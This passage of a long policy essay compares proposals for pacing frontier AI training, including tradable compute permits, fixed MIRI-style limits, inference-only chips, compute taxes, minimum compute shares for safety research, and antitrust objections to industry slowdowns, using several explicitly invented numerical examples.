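which is smaller whenever b is above zero. With k equal to 1 and both a and b equal to 0.01, computation falls from 10 units to about 7.1. Bornstein and Bedi plot the result for a range of costs, with b either fixed at 0.01 or equal to the square root of a, and computation is lower in every case. They also find that a company with a large enough free allocation ends up better off than it was without regulation. The plots come from the formulas and use no data from real companies.

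The company's allocation determines only how many allowances it sells or has to buy, and does not appear in the formula for x*. So the theorem shows that a positive price reduces computation, and a tax of b per FLOP would reduce it by the same amount. The model takes the price as given, but in a real market the price depends on how many allowances the governing body has issued.

In the example, a company that receives ten free allowances gains by using 7.1 and selling 2.9, which raises its score from −0.200 to −0.183. But if every company is alike and receives ten, all of them want to sell and none wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and each company goes back to using ten units. To sustain a price of 0.01, the governing body would have to issue about 7.1 allowances per company, and each company would then score −0.212, worse than without regulation. Some companies may still gain if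 they differ enough, but the model does not show that they gain as a group.

Most of the allocation method is poorly suited to training. A cap measured in power lets a developer with better chips do more computation per permit, but a regulator trying to limit capabilities would care about the number of FLOP. Allocating permits by past use would give most of them to whoever had trained most in the previous two years. The model also leaves out rivalry between developers. Developers may value a training run mainly because it puts them ahead of competitors, in which case they will cut their computation less when the price rises.

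The utility function arguably fits training better than inference. Scaling laws relate a model's errors to the compute used to train it, while a company's inference depends largely on how many customers it has. Capping inference alone could work against pacing, because a company that serves fewer customers has spare chips for training. But it would earn less money to pay for chips, so the net effect is uncertain.

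Bornstein and Bedi describe cap-and-trade as a system in which nobody can create new allowances, which rules out a price ceiling. Allowances are allocated for free, so there is also no auction reserve price to set a floor. Companies may bank spare allowances and face heavy penalties if they exceed their allocation.

### Permits to build computing capacity

Plan A applies permits earlier in the process, at the production stage. Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in *AI 2040* in 2026 to show how governments should handle advanced AI. Under the plan, governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production. Participating countries confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and cap the computing capacity and robots it produces. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, they auction the permits, let companies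 trade them freely, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend.

The plan's text sets a rising cap that allows production to grow fourfold a year, while Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview about the plan, describe a limit of one doubling a year. Their summary also mentions economic growth of about 85% by 2032–33. In the scenario, the United States in 2032 may have 80 million robots and computing capacity equal to five billion H100s, an NVIDIA chip from 2022. Even if each chip ran only at the rated speed of the older A100, that many could perform about 5 × 10^31 FLOP in a year, half a million times the 10^26 threshold in California's law. The permits are meant to slow an industrial explosion that has not happened, and a cap of this size would not be a constraint today.

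A permit to build a chip also differs from a permit to train with it, because the owner can use the chip for years, either to serve customers or to train models. One million A100s running at their rated speed perform about 10^28 FLOP every year until they wear out, and the owner can put them all into one training run. If governments issued permits for 100 units of new capacity in one year, 90 in the next and 81 in the third, total capacity would still grow from 100 units to 271, minus any chips that companies retired. A falling cap on building therefore slows the growth of capacity long before it reduces the amount of training that companies could do.

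In return, inspection is easier, because inspectors can count chips when factories produce them and data centres install them, without working out what each chip computes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the checks during the pause that is central to Plan A. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, halt frontier development in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. The halt limits capabilities, and the permits control how much hardware exists during it.

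The growth rate of hardware may determine whether such a halt can last. Gan models two countries whose compute doubles every six months, which is the fourfold annual growth that Plan A's text allows. The trailing country starts six months behind and would then need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Two years into a pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have much more compute. In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for 18.9 months, far short of the planned five years. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative calibration, and Gan finds that cheaper monitoring or shared safety research would extend the period. In a model like this, issuing fewer building permits would give each government more time to respond to cheating.

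Plan A does not limit the permit price. The scenario puts the price at around $200,000 per robot and treats it as a sign of how much companies want to expand. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes the arrangement as a tax on capital combined with a basic income, which leaves ownership of the machines in few hands.

Consumer hardware is a possible gap in the plan, since enough home computers could in principle replace a data centre. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that if consumer production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments could fall back on requiring permits for ordinary chips and allowing unlimited sales of chips redesigned so that they cannot train AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses other tools for the United States acting alone, including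 minimum shares of compute for given uses.

### A research cap with a tax below it

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes limiting the total compute a company uses for research and development each year, including failed runs, experiments and final training runs. He or she estimates that final training runs make up only about a tenth of this compute, though the estimate rests mainly on one company in one year. If it is roughly right, a permit scheme that counted only final runs would leave out the other nine-tenths, which developers use to find better methods.

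Each company would face a hard cap on its research compute and a progressive tax just below that cap. Small companies would pay nothing, because the tax would start only above a certain level. A separate cap on the size of any single training run would stop a company from putting its whole research budget into one model. A company could earn a higher research cap by submitting a safety case, a structured argument that it can manage faster progress safely. Christoph's multiplier also rewards safety, but by reducing the number of permits a developer needs for each FLOP.

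The essay uses the cap for harm that jumps at some level of compute, such as loss of control over an AI system, and the tax for harm that rises smoothly, such as social disruption. This is close to Weitzman's comparison of slopes, except that the essay applies both instruments to the same compute.

An invented example shows how this differs from a permit market with a price ceiling. Suppose a company may use at most 100 units of research compute, the first 50 free of tax. The tax on each further unit is $3 million more than on the one before, so it reaches $150 million at the cap. The value of the company's Qth unit, in millions of dollars, is 200 − 1.5Q. The company will use about 78 units, where the tax on another unit is about $83 million. If better methods add $100 million to the value of every unit, it will use 100 units, its cap. If they add another $100 million, it will still use 100,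 whereas in a permit market with a hard price ceiling of $150 million per unit it would use about 167.

The tax signals to a company that it is approaching its limit, and the limit holds when demand is strongest. The company then loses out, because an extra unit can be worth far more to it than the tax, and it cannot buy room from another company. If one company wants 120 units and another wants 60, and each has a cap of 100, the first has to stop at 100 even though the two together want less than their combined cap of 200. A permit market would let the first company buy the 20 units it lacks from the second.

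The essay questions whether cap-and-trade suits AI, because a FLOP at a leading laboratory and a FLOP at a start-up are not equally dangerous. This is a fair objection to unweighted permits, though risk weights or a cap on single runs would partly address it. Company limits also have problems, some of which the essay acknowledges. A firm could split into several legal entities, so the regulator would have to count related companies as one. The limits would also hold back only the leaders while others caught up. And they do not limit the industry's total compute, which grows with every new company unless the government adds an industry-wide cap.

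To enforce the limits, the regulator would start from the compute records that companies already keep. As a rough check, it could subtract the compute used for customers from everything the company owns. A dishonest company could label research as inference, but the cap on single runs provides a second defence because a very large training run is harder to disguise. Even an honest company would find some uses difficult to classify. The essay suggests counting any compute the company controls if the results help its research, which would often include generating synthetic training data.

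The essay proposes limits that would normally rise at a controlled rate, unlike a falling cap. It argues that preparation becomes more useful as dangerous capabilities get closer, so governments should aim to spend more time in that range. An early halt would come when there is less to learn, and progress would be faster than usual once it ended because chips and algorithms would have kept improving. A central body would adjust the limits, but it might react slowly, so the essay suggests automatic triggers or a preset path that applies unless somebody overrides it.

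### Combining the parts

According to TaxProf Blog (2026), Choi and Connell propose a national sales tax on the use of AI. An independent labour-market body would tie the rate to the unemployment AI causes or to changes in real wages, and a negative rate would act as a subsidy. Statisticians already measure unemployment and wages, although working out how much AI contributed would be difficult. A body in charge of training permits would have even less data to work with, since no comparable statistic exists for the danger of frontier training.

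Some of the parts also interfere with each other. Suppose Christoph's risk weights were combined with a price band of $60 million to $150 million per permit. Developer A, with its multiplier of 0.8, would pay $48 million to $120 million for 10^26 FLOP, and B, with a multiplier of 1.5, would pay $90 million to $225 million. A developer could no longer use the price ceiling to work out the most it might pay for compute, because evaluators could raise its multiplier. The body could fix each multiplier for a year at a time, but it would then react more slowly to new evidence of risk.

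Higher limits for approved safety cases raise a similar difficulty. If the body issues new permits as the reward, total compute rises above the cap even when the market price is well below the ceiling. It could instead reserve some permits within the cap, but other developers would then have fewer to buy.

| Element | World Economic Forum | Bornstein and Bedi | Plan A | felipecalerof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
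| What it limits | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Power for inference | New computing capacity and robots | Each company's research compute, and the size of single runs |
| Falling cap on training compute | A cap, with no schedule | No | No, and capacity may grow every year | No, and limits would normally rise |
| First allocation | Auction | Free, by past use and a benchmark | Auction | A limit for each company, without permits |
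| Trading | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits on price | None | None | None | None, but a progressive tax applies below the cap |
| Who sets the limits | A regulator | A governing body | The countries in the agreement | A central body, perhaps with automatic triggers |
| Enforcement | Random audits and escalating penalties | Heavy penalties for excess use | Monitored zones, chip counts and audited data centres | Company records, checks on total compute and a cap on single runs |

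## The cases for a fixed limit, a tax, or rules on how compute is used

Selling extra permits at a price ceiling may be acceptable if each extra FLOP does only slightly more harm than the one before. But if harm jumps once a model passes some level of capability, the regulator is selling permission to pass that level.

The price ceiling could be far below the expected harm from additional compute, as an invented example shows. Suppose that any model trained with more than 20 permits, or 2 × 10^27 FLOP, has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm of exceeding 20 permits is then $100 billion, but a developer that already holds 20 can buy the next one at the ceiling for $150 million. The ceiling would have to be more than 600 times as high to match the harm, and at that price the scheme would in effect have a fixed cap.

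Some people therefore want a fixed limit that companies cannot pay to exceed. Others would replace the cap with a tax, or regulate what companies do with their compute instead of how much they use for training.

### A limit that nobody can buy out of

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a fixed limit on training compute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would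 need neither. The thresholds would apply to the total compute of each run, so a developer's separate experiments would not be added together.

The agreement also bans clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Because better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute, the coalition would also restrict research into such algorithms.

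MIRI explains its thresholds by arguing that a regulator would ideally limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain. A regulator can limit compute in advance, but nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can automate AI research. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. It therefore chose a limit below the compute used to train near-frontier models of the time, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, although it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense.

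MIRI also allowed for the one to two years it expected to pass before the agreement took effect. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so by then a training run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote. MIRI admits that it is gambling on that limit being too low for superintelligence.

MIRI does not discuss how uncertainty about the line's location affects the argument. If, in the invented example, the line is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 100 permits per run, each permit added to the largest run has a 1% chance of crossing it, and the expected harm per permit is $1 billion. Expected harm then rises steadily with the size of the run instead of jumping at the line, so economists can in principle put a price on it. But that price is still almost seven times the ceiling of $150 million,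 and it rises in proportion to the damage assigned to the catastrophe. Scher and colleagues are worried about human extinction, for which many people would accept no price at all.

A permit advocate can reply that the independent body could forbid any developer to surrender more than 20 permits for one model, whatever it offers to pay. Under the strong demand described earlier, developers would buy 16.7 extra permits at the ceiling, fewer than the 20 needed for one more run of the maximum size. The price ceiling would then relax the limit on total compute but not the limit on each model. The body would have to count the compute used to train a model's predecessors toward that model's limit, or a developer could use 20 permits one year and continue training the same model the next.

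This answers the objection only if the body sets the run limit below the dangerous level. MIRI also has to guess where that level is, but its guess is much lower. One permit in the example covers 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI agreement's limit for a single run. A run at MIRI's limit costs around a million dollars, so a market for such runs would have little left to ration. Developers can also use extra permits for experiments that teach them how to do more within the run limit. Scher and colleagues deal with that by restricting research, which a permit price cannot do.

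They accept large drawbacks in return. The agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead, risking the exposure of sensitive information during inspections, and hurting industry and financial markets. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian control, though they think fewer than the present course does. They concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

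### Chips that can only run models

A second kind of fixed limit would build the restriction into the hardware. In an October 2026 article in Mint, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "hardwired pause" they had helped design. Governments would halt production of chips that can train frontier models but allow chips that can only run approved models. Some of the allowed chips would have a particular model's architecture and parameters built into the circuits. Countries would phase out their older chips as the new ones arrived. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

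Their case rests on the narrow supply chain for chips. Only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. To train a model well beyond one such as OpenAI's Astra, anyone cheating would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince everyone that the chips were being used to serve customers.

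With inference-only chips, inspectors would not have to work out what each chip is doing. But many ordinary chips would already exist when the pause began, and the Berkeley authors warn that the pause might fail without a thorough census of them. They also worry that developers of the approved models would become privileged monopolists.

A permit advocate would add that a regulator can issue more permits within weeks if safety research goes well, whereas factories would need much longer to return to making training chips. The two policies could also be combined. The Berkeley paper proposes internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could still use training chips for declared work, and permits would be one way to share out that capacity.

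### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a fixed limit in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders had announced the bill on 3 September, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has rules and a review process in place. Companies that break the law would face what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

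The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described the banned technology in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both also cover AI that could disempower humanity. Under the summary's definition, a prosecutor could argue that the ban applies to existing models because they already match people across a broad range of tasks.

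A ban on a capability faces the timing problem MIRI describes, so the pause needs a trigger that officials can check before training. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the trigger as 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI agreement. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, instead describes a threshold that the department could change as the technology advances. He calls this a permitting process, but the permits are government credentials to work on advanced AI. Neither account mentions trading them.

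Landes reported in November that the House and Senate versions were both in committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again in January. If one passed, a department would still have to decide how much training to allow when the pause ended. It could set a cap with tradable permits and keep the ban on superintelligence as a separate rule that no permit overrides.

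### A tax without a cap

A tax on compute needs no auctions, trading or banking rules. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to make companies pay for harm they cause, to share out costs and gains that fall unevenly, and to fund regulators. The possible harms they list include catastrophic risk, higher electricity bills, lost jobs and breaches of privacy.

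The practical argument for a tax is probably the better one. Governments already know how to assess, collect and audit taxes, and companies already have accountants who handle them. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills can be filibustered. A permit auction also raises money, but a law that creates a regulator and a declining cap might not qualify for reconciliation.

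Faivre and Cen consider taxes on corporate profits, on sales of AI services, and on particular activities such as electricity use. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Utilities meter electricity, so this tax is easy to calculate, but meter readings don't separate AI from other computing. Even a careful auditor would struggle to classify a search engine whose results later become training data. A tax on reserved power capacity would encourage steadier demand instead of lower use. Legislators must also choose whether to tax developers, companies that deploy AI, or data-centre owners, any of whom might move the computation abroad.

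A tax meant to pace AI training would have to fall on training FLOP. An electricity tax would also fall on uses such as customer service, and it would add less to the cost of each FLOP as chips improve. Faivre and Cen see taxation as a complement to other rules. A permit advocate can agree, because a hard price ceiling works like a tax once the permit price reaches it. While the price is within the band, though, only the cap stops total compute from growing with demand.

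### When dearer compute makes a race safer

Taxes and permits both assume that people will be safer if compute costs more. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined this in a model of competing developers. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts them all. Performance and safety depend on compute as follows:

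p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

- p is performance, and Xp is the compute a developer spends on it.
- s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, and Xs is the compute it spends on safety.
- β and α measure how quickly performance and safety grow with compute.
- θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.
- A and B are constants.

Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, making compute more expensive raises the chance of a safe outcome only if θ is greater than α/β. This means that when developers use less compute, the safety gained from lower performance must exceed the safety lost from having less compute for safety work.

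In their numerical case, α and β are both 0.5, so the turning point is θ = 1. Suppose each developer starts with a 50% chance of avoiding a disaster, and a higher price makes developers cut both uses of compute to a quarter of their earlier levels. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster double, and each developer's chance rises to 67%. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 41%. In the full model, developers can also change how they divide their compute, but the turning point is the same.

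This warning applies to permits as much as to a tax, and there is little evidence on whether it holds for AI. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know much less about how safety grows with compute than about how performance does.

A regulator could avoid the problem by charging only for compute used to improve performance. With θ at 0.5, if developers cut performance compute to a quarter of its previous level and kept safety compute unchanged, each developer's chance of avoiding a disaster would rise to 59%. The regulator would then have to distinguish performance work from safety work.

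### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project would directly regulate how frontier companies divide their compute among uses. In its example, each company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for everything that advances capabilities, including training, experiments and the AI systems that help with research. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the shares.

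Companies could try to use compute reserved for serving customers to do research, for example by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the companies' own models. They would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Safety research is harder to police because much of it also improves capabilities. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that counted capability research as safety research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The safety minimum would start at around 5% and rise once auditors had seen how the rules worked.

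These rules cover work that a permit for training runs misses. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 15 for training, 10 for experiments, 25 for AI agents that do research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. Permits for training and experiments would cover 25 units but not the agents, which run finished models, even though AI's role in building its successors was one of Amodei's two reasons for pacing. The minimum shares would limit training, experiments and agents to a combined 5 units.

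The AI Futures Project also suggests that companies doing AI research should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for that work. Customers might then get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it. The rule would slow progress most if AI were greatly speeding up research, so people who doubt it will have less reason to object.

| Activity | Permits for training and experiments | Minimum shares of 70% and 25% | Nine-month lag |
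|---|---|---|---|
| Training and experiments | Limited in total | Limited to part of the last 5% | No direct limit |
| AI agents doing research | Not covered | Limited to part of the last 5% | Older models only |
| Safety research | Not required | At least 25%, mostly published | Not required |
| Effect of buying more chips | Cap stays the same | Permitted research grows | Permitted research grows |

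The last row shows the main weakness of minimum shares. If the company in the example cuts capability research from 50 units to 5 and then quadruples its compute every year, its capability research will be back at 50 units in about 20 months. The AI Futures Project has a related doubt, which is that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research.

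The AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, judged by outside assessors. A company could then move faster when it had good evidence of safety. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press the assessors to be lenient, and that a hostile government could abuse the system. Compute shares are a cruder limit, but they treat every company alike.

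### What Gan's models add

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares these rules in an economic model. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. The chance of catastrophe per month, known as the hazard, is

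λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

- h is the danger of running a model at the current level of capability.
- k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and v is the speed of those steps.
- S is accumulated safety knowledge, which shrinks both dangers.

Slower progress gives safety knowledge (S) more time to grow, but it also means more months of exposure to the hazard (h). Whether it helps depends on how much researchers learn about safety in the extra time.

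Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and competition from an outside rival limits any delay to about a year. Gan's own assumptions are that compute doubles every six months and that, at full speed, the company spends 50% on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk to 40%, so a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

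The main result is about a regulator who promises both a monthly limit on risk and a delay of no more than 12 months. In Gan's best plan known to work, the company spends the first year entirely on safety. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the full-speed development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety. The regulator can then keep both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level the risk is 8% instead of 75%. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and so lose 13% of the value of five years' service. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule allows the regulator to keep both promises.

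With minimum shares, the risk depends on how productive safety research is, but the date of the final milestone does not. Gan's version leaves 7.7% of compute for capability research, and that milestone arrives at month 30 regardless. If safety research achieves nothing, these shares increase the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live longer with dangerous models and gain no protection. Under a limit on risk, the delay varies instead, growing to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

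Gan does not model permits, but a falling cap, like the minimum shares, can delay stronger models without making anyone use the time for safety.

A second paper by Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), examines whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Suppose customers can lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months. If the company takes compute only from customers and spends most of the extra safety effort early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. Every new capability still arrives on its original date. A permit scheme for training could not produce this reduction, because it comes without any change to training.

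Whether safety compute should come from customers or capability research depends on what happens to research chips when the period ends. If customers could then use more than 63.5% of all compute, they would lose a great deal from delay, so taking the safety compute from them would be the smaller loss. Capability research should contribute too if that share is lower, or if it takes more than about 64% of compute at the start. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, which imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, but it suggests that slowing capability research may be the smaller loss.

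These percentages all come from a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan describes the inputs as judgments and notes that other forecasters put the chance of catastrophe far below 75%. Most of the results depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

### Permits that count research as a whole

A permit system could borrow from these rules by requiring permits for all compute that does not serve outside customers, except compute used for published safety research. In the earlier example, the company would need permits for 50 units, including the 25 its AI agents use. If each unit is 10^26 FLOP and a permit for one unit costs $100 million, moving 10 units to published safety work would save the company $1 billion. It could sell those ten permits to a rival, so capability research across the industry would stay at the cap while safety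 research grew. The cap would also stay fixed as companies bought more chips, whereas a minimum share for safety would let capability research grow.

Like minimum shares, this version needs auditors who can tell compute that serves customers from compute used for internal research. It also brings back the original objection in a new form, because under a hard ceiling a company could buy as much automated research as it could afford, even with a limit on the size of each training run. The body would need either a soft ceiling or a separate limit on research agents, such as the nine-month lag.

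## The case against limiting training compute

Some critics of pacing reject permits and every other restraint described so far. They argue that a cap would protect today's leading companies, that it is too early to impose one, or that a country that limits its own developers will let a rival take the lead.

### The cartel objection

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, President Trump's science and technology adviser David Sacks told Amodei and Altman in a post to go ahead and slow down. He argues in the post, quoted by Townhall, that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and need nobody's permission to do so. He says they already have reasons to be careful, because they could owe huge damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and because customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. He sees their request for regulation and an antitrust waiver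 as a bid to form a cartel and police competitors that are not even at the frontier.

*Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an October article in The American Conservative, argues that the leading companies would profit from regulation. They can afford compliance costs that would put a start-up out of business. Regulation could also hold back open models, which anyone can download and which threaten the leaders' business. The leaders lose money partly because each has to match the others' spending on training, and a joint slowdown would let them all spend less without fear that a more ambitious rival would overtake them. The article compares them to the railway companies that lobbied for a rule requiring every railway to publish its rates, which stopped members of a railway cartel from secretly undercutting each other.

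The railway comparison fits permits closely, because cartels often collapse when their members cheat, and a permit registry with audits and penalties would make cheating much harder. The main difference is who collects the money that scarcity creates. Under the invented demand curve used earlier, P = 400 − 3Q, developers would use about 133 permits' worth of compute without a cap and 100 with it, giving up 33 units worth about $1.7 billion to them. If the government gives the 100 permits away, developers as a group still gain as long as each lost unit would have taken more than $50 million of profit from rivals, which is plausible in a race. If the government auctions the permits, developers also pay $10 billion, and the break-even figure rises to $350 million per unit.

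The cartel objection is therefore strong if permits are given away for free, but much weaker if they are auctioned, because newcomers can also bid. An auction would not reduce the fixed costs of compliance, so the law would still need to exempt small developers.

Sacks would rather each company slowed down on its own, but product liability only deters harm that a company can pay for. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought stock-market listings at valuations of $1 trillion or more, while the catastrophe in the earlier example would cause $10 trillion in damage. Each company also has a reason to keep going while the other does. Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies to agree not to build it, but an American court might find such an agreement illegal.

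### Antitrust law and statutory limits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements, including price fixing, bid rigging and limits on output, without examining their effects. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that an agreement among rivals only to slow the growth of capabilities could fall under the per se rule, in which case a safety argument would probably not save it. A court would look much more favorably on companies that fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable.

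Safety might be a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that said it had banned competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe buildings. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, thinks this decision arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees, arguing, according to Clubic, that agreements to prevent catastrophe increase output and that the law protects restraints that support legitimate cooperation.

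On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies violated antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, mainly through public statements on 12 September, and that the agreement makes paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), and they accept that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

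The companies have wanted different kinds of protection. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who distrusts companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time.

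Other officials think existing antitrust law leaves enough room for safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes their main precedent, a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. That reasoning could cover model vulnerabilities and incident reports, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development. Such guidance also leaves private plaintiffs free to sue. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts wanted guidance, and almost none wanted an exemption. One of them thought the best policy was to regulate AI developers in advance.

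A statutory cap avoids most of these problems, because developers that obey a law are not agreeing with each other to limit output. The Supreme Court has also held since 1961 that companies may lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. A permit law would need no general antitrust exemption and would be better without one, because developers could then still face prosecution for rigging bids at the permit auction or agreeing to leave permits unused.

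Developers would also have to be careful about agreements on safety. The European Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion after they agreed not to reduce emissions beyond the legal requirement. If permits carried risk weights, developers that agreed among themselves to adopt only the minimum safeguards could face a similar case.

A lawful limit can still serve incumbents. The American Conservative's other historical parallel is the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, which was authorized by statute and let trade associations draft the codes for their own industries. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes a similar complaint about pacing, objecting to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules. If the leading laboratories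 drafted the cap schedule, the scheme could be legal and still work much like a cartel.

### The premature regulation objection

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, are open to pacing but doubt that the case for it is strong enough yet. Their August paper, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, examined the July open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. They found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but little evidence on how much this speeds up AI progress. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that capabilities had begun to grow faster with its Mythos models, whereas independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August.

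Fist, Khan and colleagues write in a companion essay, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. They propose that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute into serving customers, safety research or defences against AI misuse. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do now.

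Until then, Fist and colleagues want any new measure to meet five conditions:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

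A falling cap on all training compute is poorly targeted because most training is harmless. Exempting small runs would help, but the cap would still cover large models that turn out to be safe. The cap is less of a problem for the spread of existing AI, because running a finished model requires no permit and developers can use spare training chips to serve customers. However, companies often make AI cheaper by training a small model to imitate a large one, so the cap would still slow the spread unless the law exempted that work.

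The price ceiling matters most for the condition about cost. Suppose the risks prove imaginary and demand is strong, at 500 − 3Q. A fixed cap of 100 permits then prevents training that would be worth $6.7 billion a year to developers. A hard ceiling of $150 million per permit reduces that loss to $3.75 billion, and further growth in demand would not increase it as long as the slope stays the same. Customers would lose too, and the harm from a delayed medical discovery could be far greater than these figures suggest.

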